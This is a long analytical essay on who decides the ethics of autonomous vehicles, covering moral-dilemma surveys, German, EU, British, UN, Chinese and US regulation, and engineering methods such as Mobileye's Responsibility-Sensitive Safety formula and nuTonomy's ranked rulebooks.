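When a car is about to kill one of two people, it cannot follow an instruction to treat them equally without a further rule. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. The car could satisfy this by choosing at random, alternating between the two kinds of victim from one crash to the next, or always staying on course.

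These rules can give very different results. Suppose that a mother and her child are in the car's path, and that it can save either one by swerving left or right. If it stays on course, it treats them impartially but kills both. A sensible version of the impartial rule would have to rule out staying on course and choose at random between the two swerves.

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman asked 102 people to judge dilemmas about age, gender and status. Each dilemma offered one of the three rules as the impartial option. Participants chose staying on course 76% of the time when it was offered, random choice 67% and alternation 61%. They took the impartial option in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of those between a doctor and a homeless person, but in only 41% of those between a child and an elderly person. Most answers to the age dilemmas favoured saving the young, a preference that Bigman's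 earlier work had questioned.

| Alternative to choosing between young and old | Share who would save the young |
|---|---|
| None | 96.1% |
| Treat their lives equally | 22.2% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 38.8% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 58.8% |

The rows come from different samples, and the last sample is small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Even so, a carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion on age could find a majority for either policy by choosing how to word the question. The studies agree much more closely on gender and fitness, where most people want the car to ignore the difference. Most people also want it to ignore status when the survey lets them say so directly.

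Later researchers have not always distinguished between the possible meanings of equality. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of group discussions with an AI teammate, added an equal-treatment option to a driverless-car dilemma in response to the criticism of forced choices. But it equates this option with randomisation, which was less popular than staying on course among Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman's participants.

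Some people would rather have no such rule. In *Who lives, who dies?* (2019), a poll of more than 21,000 drivers by the AA, a British motoring organisation, more than a third preferred not to think about these decisions until they happened, though a programmer has to make them in advance. Another 59% said that if they were the passenger, the car should put them at risk when the alternatives endangered more lives. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, with 254 and 269 participants, in which people preferred to leave such decisions to a human driver rather than to AI, a preference that visitors to the Moral Machine also could not express.

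### Time pressure and virtual roads

People clicking through pictures at home can think for as long as they like, unlike drivers in an emergency. In *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019) adapted the Moral Machine's pictures to test whether time to think changes people's choices. In their first study, a car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger, and participants had either 5 or 30 seconds to choose. Participants sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time when they had 5 seconds and 36.5% of the time when they had 30.

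Frank and colleagues also asked some participants to imagine themselves as the passenger and others as the pedestrian. The imagined passengers sacrificed the pedestrian in 32.4% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the imagined pedestrians. Participants were therefore more likely to save the person they imagined being, though most imagined passengers still chose their own death. People may be more willing to sacrifice themselves in a questionnaire than to accept a car of their own that would do so. The researchers also excluded a quarter of the participants for answering too slowly or too quickly for their group, which makes the comparison between fast and slow answers less reliable.

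Other researchers have had people drive in virtual reality. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), 105 participants wore headsets and drove down a suburban street in fog. An obstacle appeared in each lane, and the driver had either one or four seconds to choose which one to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals and people.

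The researchers then tested whether a single number for each obstacle, its "value of life", could predict the drivers' choices. Leaving aside any preference for a lane, if obstacle A has the value *a* and obstacle B the value *b*, the model's prediction is:

probability of sparing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

When drivers had four seconds to decide, the model gave a boy a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12. The difference of 0.64 gives the boy a 65.5% chance of survival. The model predicted about 92% of the choices correctly, and a simpler one that gave everyone in a category, such as single humans, the same value predicted 91%. This is weak evidence that drivers cared little about age, because the analysis had only 909 trials for 153 pairs of obstacles, or about six per pair.

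In some trials one lane was empty, so a driver who hit the obstacle in the other lane had almost certainly made a mistake. Drivers did this in 2.8% of such trials when they had four seconds to decide and in 12% when they had one. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that severe time pressure makes human decisions less consistent, and count this in favour of letting software decide. It is also a reason not to design software that copies split-second choices, since some of them are accidental.

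Virtual reality seems to make little difference to people's answers. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared six set-ups, from plain text to full immersion, and found that people made very similar decisions in all of them. The options people are given may therefore affect their answers more than how realistic the scene looks.

These studies all involve an unavoidable crash. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) instead studied ordinary, non-lethal traffic. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules and whether there was a collision, and asked people how acceptable the driving was. Professional ethicists judged written descriptions or video clips in one study, and members of the public judged more immersive simulations in another. The driver's character had a stronger and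 more consistent effect than rule-breaking or collisions. The ethicists also tended to agree with one another even when they favoured different moral theories.

This moves the research closer to the decisions that cars make all day, but the results are hard to turn into software. People may judge a human driver who is rushing an injured passenger to hospital differently from one who is speeding while drunk. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a driverless car's goals and its style of braking and accelerating could stand in for a driver's character, though people may not judge a machine's driving style as they judge a person's motives. The agreement among ethicists also calls for some caution, since the team invited nearly 4,000 of them and analysed answers from 457.

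### How much authority the answers should have

Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues argue that a car's decisions should be based on the decisions people make in the same context. In a reply to their study, *Commentary: Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Keeling (2017) accuses them of deriving an "ought" from an "is". Most drivers hit the man rather than the boy, but that fact alone doesn't show what a car ought to do. They could add the principle that human snap judgements determine what is right, but then they would have to defend it. Keeling doubts that they could, because a car's designers have time to think and people reasonably expect them to do better than a frightened driver.

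Keeling would instead start from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism, but those theories conflict, and somebody would still have to choose between them. The objection also has less force against the Moral Machine, whose visitors were in no hurry. "The Moral Machine experiment" also makes a more modest claim, that the public's preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". But the same paper sounds much less modest when it looks forward to a community deciding what is right and then making sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

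Some researchers now compare language models with these averages. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which models judge 10,000 dilemmas like the Moral Machine's. The closer a model's nine effects are to the human ones, the higher its score for "alignment" with human preferences. A model that ignored social status would score lower for that, although ignoring status was the most common slider setting among the Moral Machine's own visitors.

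The philosopher John Harris rejects using surveys to decide what the car should do. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, who disagree with most of his argument, report that he compares this to settling whether the world is flat by asking what people would prefer. In his view, public morality grows slowly out of history, law, art and experience, while a game collects only uninformed reactions. Harris also accuses the team behind the game of ignoring the law. An English court ruled in 1884 that necessity did not excuse killing an innocent person, and convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating their cabin boy to survive.

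Paulo and colleagues answer that the law can change, and that public preferences are a normal reason to change it in a democracy, within the limits of constitutional rights. Like Nyholm and Smids, they also distinguish between an emergency like the sailors' and a rule planned in advance. Experiments have found that the order and wording of a dilemma sway the judgements of professional philosophers as well as those of the uninformed public. Experts therefore share this weakness with everybody else, but that does not make anybody's first reaction a good basis for a rule.

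The comparison with a flat earth goes too far if, as Himmelreich argues, the choice of a crash rule is partly political. A fair way of sharing risk, unlike the shape of the earth, plausibly depends on what people can accept. Harris's point about majorities is stronger. Paulo and colleagues themselves give the example of a population that is 70% elderly and votes to save the elderly. Such a vote would not meet the standard of public reason, because it gives the young no reason to accept the result.

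Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine's creators, defends it on narrower grounds. He sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists, but regrets that Germany's ethics commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, particularly where the specialists disagreed. On this view, a survey informs the people who decide and shows them which decisions they will need to explain. The philosopher Patrick Lin is likewise quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* as saying that the Moral Machine's big value was to "sniff out key areas of disagreement".

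A warning of this kind needs evidence about behaviour, even though it does not derive an "ought" from an "is". Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash when a driverless car sacrifices children, and say that people's willingness to buy the cars and tolerate them on the road will depend on whether they find the rules palatable. The Moral Machine tested neither prediction, because its visitors said what a car should do but not whether they would refuse to buy one that did something else. The team had already found in 2016 that people may approve of a car they would not want to own.

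### From survey answers to rules

A rule could come from public preference, and this origin would be fairly easy to explain, since a company could tell its customers that the car does what most people chose. It is unclear whether any company has done this. Frank and colleagues mention in passing that researchers used the Moral Machine's data to train algorithms "such as those implemented in autonomous vehicles", but they name no manufacturer. Neither do Bigman and Gray, nor the Moral Machine team in its reply. A carmaker may still have used the data, since anyone could download them and a company would not have to announce that it had.

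In the clearest official decision on the subject, Germany's transport ministry followed its ethics commission and ruled out age and gender as grounds for choosing a victim. This conflicts with the third-largest effect in the Moral Machine survey, a preference for sparing the young. The commission reported in 2017, a year before the survey's results appeared, so its position was not a response to them.

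A carmaker that wanted to use the results would also find much of them impractical. Its software would have to recognise an executive or a homeless person just before a crash, and Bigman and Gray note that ignoring such features is closer to what the cars can do. Rules that save people before animals and more people before fewer are easier to implement, and most of the studies support both. But engineers could have thought of these rules without 40 million survey answers, so a car that followed them would not show that they came from the public.

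## Rules written by governments and expert commissions

The origins of official rules should be the easiest to trace, since governments normally publish the text and name the body responsible for it. Germany's ban on choosing crash victims by age is a good test of this, because it went from an expert commission into national law, and then apparently into European law, in about five years.

### The history of rule 9

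In September 2016 the German transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring club ADAC, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017 without surveying citizens, though Bonnefon would have liked it to.

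Rule 9 covers unavoidable crashes. Distinguishing between people by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, is "strictly prohibited". Designers must not offset victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". The people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in creating them.

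The commission based the rule on human dignity, which the first article of the German constitution protects. Its reasoning resembles a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, even if they had only minutes to live. Letting carmakers weigh lives against each other would seem inconsistent with that judgment.

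The ban on offsetting victims is hard to reconcile with the permission to reduce the number of injuries. The commission explained that a car must not kill someone who is in no danger in order to save several others, but that if several people are already in danger, it may be reasonable to save as many as possible. Its members said they had not fully agreed on this and called for more research. They were firm about age but unsure about the number of people, whereas the Moral Machine's visitors had almost equally strong preferences about both.

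The German parliament turned part of the rule into law in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. Section 1e of the act requires an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce damage. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must consider the importance of each, giving human life the highest priority. If human lives are at risk whatever the car does, the system must not weigh them further on the basis of personal characteristics. The clause omits the ban on offsetting victims, which the commission had found hard to explain, and the protection for people who have no part in creating the risk.

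A year later the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles and at first covered only small production runs. Under its second annex, when a risk to human life is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The wording is so close to the German clause that German influence seems very likely. The Commission adopts such regulations after a vote by a committee of national officials, so the European Parliament did not have to vote on the wording.

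Under the annex's next provision, which has no counterpart in the German clause, the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside. A strict reading would cap *w*, the weight of an occupant's death relative to a cyclist's, at 1 in the example of the cyclist and the lorry. A car that always put the people inside first, as a Mercedes representative promised in 2016, would break this provision. But the provision is in the annex's part on emergencies, so it is less clear whether it also governs a car's position in its lane in ordinary driving.

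The origin of the rule on age is therefore documented, but a passenger in Lisbon would have to trace a line in a technical annex back through a German statute to a commission that met in Berlin. The rule is also easy for manufacturers to follow, because a car that cannot tell people's ages already complies with it.

### The European move from dilemmas to risk

The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 had 14 members, including Bonnefon. Its 20 non-binding recommendations covered privacy and responsibility as well as safety. The group's main proposal on fairness follows from its argument that dilemmas are only the extreme end of ordinary risk management.

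The group wanted policymakers to compare the harm each category of road user suffers with its exposure to traffic. Pedestrians and cyclists suffer disproportionate harm by this measure, so a car may have to drive differently near a cyclist to give the cyclist the same protection as other road users. The group thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It would accept the car's behaviour in such a crash as ethical if that behaviour resulted from a continuous distribution of risk that improved road safety and equality between categories of road users.

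This proposal is hard to reconcile with rule 9, which needs a clear boundary between an unavoidable crash and everything that happens before it. On a narrow street with a child on one pavement and a pensioner on the other, slowing down protects both. If the car also moves away from the child, because children sometimes run into the road, it moves towards the pensioner. Nobody faces unavoidable danger, so the German clause does not apply. Over many millions of passes, though, some pensioners will die who would otherwise have lived, and the public's preference for sparing children will have entered the software through ordinary driving. The designer can fairly reply that the car responds to unpredictable movement, not to the value of a young life, but the pensioners run the same risk either way.

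The group also asked developers to make the software's decisions less opaque and asked governments to involve the public in choosing shared principles for dilemmas. Engineers have since based planning algorithms on parts of the report.

### How Britain chose its standard

Britain began with the question of how safe a driverless car has to be. The government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles gave the task to two independent bodies that recommend legal reforms, one for England and Wales and one for Scotland. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022) held three public consultations, the last of them between December 2020 and March 2021, and offered three candidate standards:

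- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

An example with invented numbers shows how much these standards differ. Suppose that 90 of every 100 drivers are careful and have 2 crashes per million miles, while the other 10 are drunk, tired or looking at their phones and have 22. If they all drive the same distance, the average is (90 × 2 + 10 × 22) / 100, or 4 crashes per million miles. A driverless car with 3 crashes per million miles is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than nine out of ten drivers. The standard based on fault would allow all 3 crashes if other people caused them, but would not allow any that the car caused.

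Everyone who responded agreed that driverless cars should be safer overall than human drivers, but disagreed about the rest. The commissions therefore recommended a law requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. The experts set out the options and left an elected politician to decide, which fits Himmelreich's view that such choices are political.

In 2022, the UK government proposed a "competent and careful" safety standard for self-driving vehicles. In the consultation that followed, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. According to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), the government introduced its bill in the House of Lords in November 2023. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024. It requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful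 and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with the vehicles than without them.

### What "careful and competent" means

The standard of a competent and careful driver comes from British criminal law. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what such a driver would do. It is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and the danger would be obvious to such a driver. Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. Courts apply the standard after the event to one driver on one occasion, whereas the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses it to decide beforehand whether software may drive at all.

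The government asked for views on this in a call for evidence between June and September 2025. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary, reports 80 responses, 65 from organisations and 15 from individuals. The organisations included 11 safety and road user groups, nine insurers and seven developers or manufacturers, but no disability groups. Percentages from such a small, self-selected group show the positions of interested parties, but are poor evidence of what the public thinks.

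Most respondents described careful and competent driving as a set of behaviours, such as smooth control, anticipating hazards and paying particular attention to vulnerable road users. A few thought nobody could define it, since case law contains no absolute standard for careless driving either. Some considered the standard too low because it seemed to accept the present number of deaths, while others thought it was reasonable and already higher than the average.

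The government kept the standard in the draft principles it published for consultation on 17 June 2026. That paper, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the average includes impaired, distracted and drunk drivers, so a careful and competent driver is better than average. Officials rejected a higher standard partly because nobody had defined one they could measure. They also thought it would go beyond the international rules and delay cars that might save lives. The standard got moderate support in six public workshops that the department had commissioned.

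Two government agencies have adapted the framework that examiners use in driving tests to make the phrase "careful and competent driver" testable. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British paper argues that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers, and the roads will become safer.

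Software that passes a driving test may plausibly be fit to drive, but passing does not guarantee it. A person who takes the test has a lifetime of experience with people and objects, most of which the examiner can safely take for granted. Software might pass the same test and still fail in a situation that any new driver would understand. Some respondents also pointed out that automated vehicles may vary less than human drivers, so they could be consistently wrong in the same scenario. A fault in the software can therefore endanger people wherever the fleet drives, rather than only those who encounter a single bad driver.

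### The ten draft principles

Under the Department for Transport's draft, self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, the official guidance for road users
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
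8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. suit the territory where they operate

None of the draft's ten principles forbids choosing a victim by age, gender or other personal features. Principle 6 comes closest to a crash rule, stating that a vehicle should minimise the potential for harm when safety risks occur. Taken alone, that wording resembles the utilitarian rule.

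Principle 6 is also the draft's main provision on how risk is distributed. Under it, a vehicle should try to minimise the danger to the people inside it and to everyone else on the road, without causing a "disproportionate increase in risk" for any one group. This provision grew out of a proposal for a principle on equality and fairness. Of the 59 people and organisations who answered the question about that proposal, 85% supported it. Opponents argued that the coming UN rules already dealt with fairness, or that fairness had nothing to do with road safety.

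An "increase" must be measured against something, presumably the risk from human drivers. Adding invented figures for human drivers to the example of the cyclist and the lorry shows what the principle might allow.

| Deaths per billion passes | Cyclists | Occupants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Driverless car, middle of the lane | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Driverless car, nearer the lorry | 1 | 2 | 3 |

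Both positions are safer than human driving for occupants and cyclists, but the middle of the lane removes two thirds of the occupants' risk and only a quarter of the cyclists'. Principle 6 guards against a disproportionate increase in risk but not clearly against a disproportionate benefit. The instruction to minimise risk might favour the position nearer the lorry, where the total risk is lower, but a manufacturer could argue that the middle of the lane minimises the risk to the vehicle's occupants. The draft does not settle which reading is right. The transport secretary must also have "particular regard" to the principles when authorising a vehicle, which gives the government more room for judgement than a fixed test would.

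Under Principle 7, a vehicle should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, among others. A British car may therefore have to treat people differently because of their age in ordinary traffic, and this same practice creates the difficulty with the child and the pensioner.

Principle 10 matters most for software that learns from people. When a developer uses data from human drivers, or compares its vehicle with them, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances and be "sufficiently representative" of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired, pay attention and follow the traffic rules. A company therefore could not train its cars on American roads and assume that the result suits a British roundabout, or treat everything its customers do at the wheel as good driving. It would have to filter the data, but many legal habits would remain, because a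 driver can be sober, attentive and within the speed limit and still leave cyclists less room than they would like.

### Two omissions: a number and an explanation

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against it because driverless cars will at first be too few, and operate in too few places, to produce enough data for a statistically significant result.

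The arithmetic supports this, at least for deaths. Suppose careful drivers cause one death in every 200 million miles, and a fleet of driverless cars has not yet caused any. If the fleet were only as safe as those drivers, the probability of it driving *N* million miles without causing a death would be about e^(−*N*/200). This probability falls to 5% at about 600 million miles, so the fleet would have to drive that far without causing a death before its record was convincing evidence that it was safer. The department's paper cites research on 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in the United States with nobody at the wheel, less than a tenth of the distance needed. Injuries and minor collisions are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles.

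The department also had trouble finding a fair benchmark. Danger varies by road type, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions, so local comparisons are unreliable. Casualty counts come too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. The government will instead monitor the fleet and publish a report on its performance every year.

The decision on explainability is more relevant to the 2018 claim. In 2025 the government proposed principles that would not cover explainability, cyber security or the ability to drive without human monitoring. Of the 61 who answered, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed. Those who wanted a principle on explainability argued that people need to understand why a vehicle behaved as it did before they can trust it. They added that leaving explainability out could weaken ethical oversight and make unfair treatment harder to detect.

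In 2026 the British government answered that cyber security and explainability "are best dealt with elsewhere". It pointed to another policy paper for cyber security but did not say where explainability would be dealt with. The respondents' argument was mostly about explaining individual manoeuvres, which is different from explaining who chose the rules behind them. Britain is writing its rules through an unusually open process, but it is postponing the question of what passengers and pedestrians should be able to find out about a particular car.

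### After the consultation closed

The consultation ended on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The next day, ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). ITS UK called the draft a strong and sensible foundation but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Companies would otherwise have to guess what words such as "disproportionate" mean.

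In October the London Assembly, which scrutinises the city's mayor, questioned who should decide whether to permit driverless passenger services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that central government makes this decision but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The committee wants to move the power to London. It also doubts that safety figures from American cities will apply to London's complicated streets, a worry similar to the one behind principle 10.

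The government did not appear to have responded to the consultation by early December 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the minister Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government would submit the statement for approval in 2027, subject to the consultation's results. All ten principles could therefore still change. The Department for Transport expects the wider legal framework to be in place in the second half of 2027.

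### The United Nations regulation

British officials have tried to stay close to the rules of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose forum on vehicle regulations has members well beyond Europe. The forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules take the form of two instruments because countries belong to different treaties. Countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, such as Britain and the members of the EU, can use UN Regulation 185. A global technical regulation serves as a template for others, including China and the United States.

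Sources disagree about when Regulation 185 takes effect. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives late July 2026, while the British government expected early 2027. The later date is more likely, because governments have six months to object to a new regulation of this type.

Government delegations wrote the global rules for automated driving, with industry bodies taking part. The work took roughly ten years, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The ministry quoted in Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says China led the drafting of the core contents, with the EU, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan as partners. Ordinary road users had little chance to influence such a long and technical process.

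The international rules require a vehicle to drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible tests and continuous monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. The rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument in which the manufacturer supports its claims about the vehicle's safety with evidence. Sidley notes that they set no single measure of performance. Britain's preference for behaviours over a numerical target therefore matches the international approach.

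The UN rules also require manufacturers to give users clear guidance on how the system works and where its limits are, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international motoring federation FIA. This guidance should help owners use the car safely, but it does not have to explain who decided how much room the car leaves a cyclist. Cyclists may also never see the guidance.

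### China and the United States

China's Ministry of Science and Technology published an ethics guideline for driving automation in July 2025. Wang (2025), in *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation*, reports that the guideline applies to developers, manufacturers and users, and calls for minimising harm to humans in an unavoidable accident. This is closer to the utilitarian rule than the German commission's position, although "harm to humans" could mean the number of people hurt, the severity of their injuries or both.

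The guideline assigns responsibility by level of automation. The human driver is responsible when the car has only assistance systems. At the intermediate levels, the driver, the developer or the manufacturer is responsible, depending on the situation. At full automation, the driving system is generally the "primary responsible entity". This is odd, because software cannot compensate a victim or stand trial, and a court would still have to identify the company or person behind it.

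China's guideline goes further on public education than the British draft does. Gong Ke, a member of the national subcommittee on AI ethics, told Wang's newspaper that most people lack the specialist knowledge to judge the technology, and that companies under commercial pressure may exaggerate what it can do or conceal its risks. The guideline therefore contains norms for educating and communicating with the public, which are meant to prevent misuse and build trust and ethical consensus. The public learns about the technology from the organisations that develop and sell it. Wang's account mentions the public's values but no public consultation on the choice of rules.

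China's industry ministry told Xinhua in June 2026 that it was speeding up mandatory national standards, which would include stronger requirements for user training and information. China Daily published *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* on 6 August 2026.

In September 2016, the United States came closest to what the Moral Machine team later asked for. Its Department of Transportation published a voluntary policy that invited manufacturers to describe how they had handled 15 topics, including ethical considerations. The department recognised that safety, mobility and obeying the law can conflict, for instance when a car has to cross a solid line to get round an obstacle. It wanted the algorithms for such conflicts to be "developed transparently", with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

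In September 2017, after the policy had been in place for a year, the department replaced it under a new administration with a shorter version covering 12 topics. The new version kept consumer education but dropped the section on ethics, which the department described as a matter for further discussion and research. Both versions were voluntary, so dropping the section changed no legal duty, and it is hard to know how much it affected any car.

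Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the federal government was working on new safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, to deal with mishaps involving cars already in service. Federal rules normally go through public comment, so these were probably still unfinished at the end of the year. The global technical regulation is not a substitute by itself, because it binds American manufacturers only if the government writes it into national law.

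### What remains for engineers to decide

All of these texts leave a large part of the choice to the people who build the software. Even the German clause, which is unusually specific, gives human life the highest priority but provides no way to compare a small risk of death with a larger risk of injury. Suppose that braking harder whenever a pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van would save one pedestrian's life in every billion passes, but would give one passenger in 10,000 a sore neck. That is 100,000 sore necks for each life saved. If life always came first, however small the risk, the car would have to brake hard every time, and by the same logic it probably shouldn't be driven at all. An engineer who wants the car to be usable has to decide how many minor injuries count as much as one death.

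Applying Britain's principle 6 also requires someone to choose which road users form a group, which human drivers provide the baseline, and how large an increase in risk is disproportionate. A company could, for example, treat cyclists and pedestrians as one group and use a large improvement in safety for pedestrians to offset a small increase in risk for cyclists.

A regulator may catch this when it examines the manufacturer's safety case. But some respondents to the British call for evidence complained that the system relies too heavily on cases written by manufacturers, without enough independent scrutiny. The manufacturer proposes how to measure harm, supplies the evidence about it, and knows far more about the software than the official who reviews the case.

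## How principles become software

Before software can follow a principle such as "keep a safe distance", someone has to turn it into numbers or find examples that a network can learn it from. Engineers can use a fixed rule, a weight or training examples, and their choice affects how easily an outsider could later find out who decided how much risk a cyclist should bear.

### A safe distance as a formula

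Researchers at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, turned the safe following distance into a formula as part of a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Under this model, a gap is safe if the car behind can stop in time even when the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains the formula and proves that it works. In slightly simpler symbols than Hasuo's, it is:

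minimum gap = *rt* + ½*at*² + (*r* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *f*² / 2*B*

- *r* is the speed of the rear car, which is the driverless one
- *f* is the speed of the front car
- *t* is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake
- *a* is the fastest the rear car might accelerate during that delay
- *b* is how hard the rear car then brakes
- *B* is the hardest the front car can brake

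If the result is below zero, any gap is enough.

The formula covers the worst case, in which the rear car speeds up for its whole response time before braking. The first two terms give the distance it travels during that time, and the third gives the distance it then needs to stop. The last term is the distance the front car covers while it brakes. Hasuo's proof involves checking the gap at only two moments, at the start and when the rear car stops. As long as the front car can brake harder than the rear car, the gap is always smallest at one of these moments, so cars that are apart at both never touch.

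Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². An engineer still has to choose *b*.

| Distance in metres | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car, before it brakes | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Rear car, while it brakes | 32.00 | 21.33 |
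| Front car, while it brakes (subtracted) | 14.06 | 14.06 |
| Minimum gap | 25.7 | 15.0 |

The higher value shortens the gap by more than 10 metres. If every car were 4.5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, the lane could carry about 2,770 cars an hour instead of 1,790. But on a wet road the rear car might be able to brake at only 4 m/s². If it were following at 15 metres, in the worst case it would hit the stopped car in front at about 33 km/h. The people in the front car would bear that risk although they had no say in the value of *b*. Even on a dry road, harder braking gives the driver behind less time to react.

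The definitions of *b* do not determine its value. Hasuo calls it the hardest comfortable braking, while Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes it as the least braking that a human driver could reasonably be expected to use. Mobileye thinks the industry and standards bodies should agree on this and the other values, probably with help from regulators. The minimum gap also depends on the response time, and falls from 25.7 to 20.9 metres with braking of 4 m/s² and the 0.3-second response time that Hasuo gives as an example.

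Mobileye's RSS takes its idea of responsibility from what people commonly expect of drivers. Its five principles are not to hit the car in front, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something other drivers give, to be careful where visibility is poor, and to avoid a crash if that is possible without causing another. When two cars approach each other head-on because one is in the wrong lane, Mobileye expects both to brake, and the one in the wrong lane to brake harder.

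Mobileye promises that a car following the model "will never cause an accident". This is a promise about blame, since a car hemmed in on all sides cannot avoid a collision if the cars around it close in. Hasuo's proof likewise assumes that other drivers behave responsibly. Hasuo also notes that unclear responsibility exposes manufacturers to unexpected liability, so they have a commercial reason to want a precise definition of blame.

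The RSS model provides little guidance on who should be safer when several paths are acceptable. Mobileye's web page *responsibility sensitive safety* explains that a car must swerve around a sudden obstacle, even across a lane line, if this would not cause a different collision. But in the earlier example of the cyclist and the lorry, the middle of the lane and the position nearer the lorry could both keep the required sideways distance, and RSS would then allow either.

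### Ranking the rules

A car that swerves across a lane line breaks one rule to obey another, so its software must specify which rule takes priority. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for this that the researchers' company, nuTonomy, used on its driverless cars. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, and each rule is a formula that scores how badly a path violates it. The score for a speed limit could be the number of seconds the car spends above it, so a car that has to break the limit will do so as briefly as possible.

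Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy the car transfers to their bodies. This makes the car slow down as much as it can before a crash. The score also contains a value judgement, because the same energy gets the same score even though it would injure a frail person more than a healthy one.

If all the rules have a definite order, the software compares two paths on the highest rule and moves down to the next only when they tie. A car that cannot stop before an obstacle will therefore cross a double line, because avoiding collisions ranks higher than staying in lane. But if there is an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle, because Censi and colleagues rank avoiding crashes that would be the car's fault above avoiding crashes that others cause. In their experiment, the car took a different path when the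 two kinds of crash had the same rank.

Taken literally, this ranking would make a car accept a deadly crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a minor one that was its own fault, unless a higher rule about harm prevented it. Any strict ranking has this problem, because the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. The German clause that gives human life the highest priority has the same problem.

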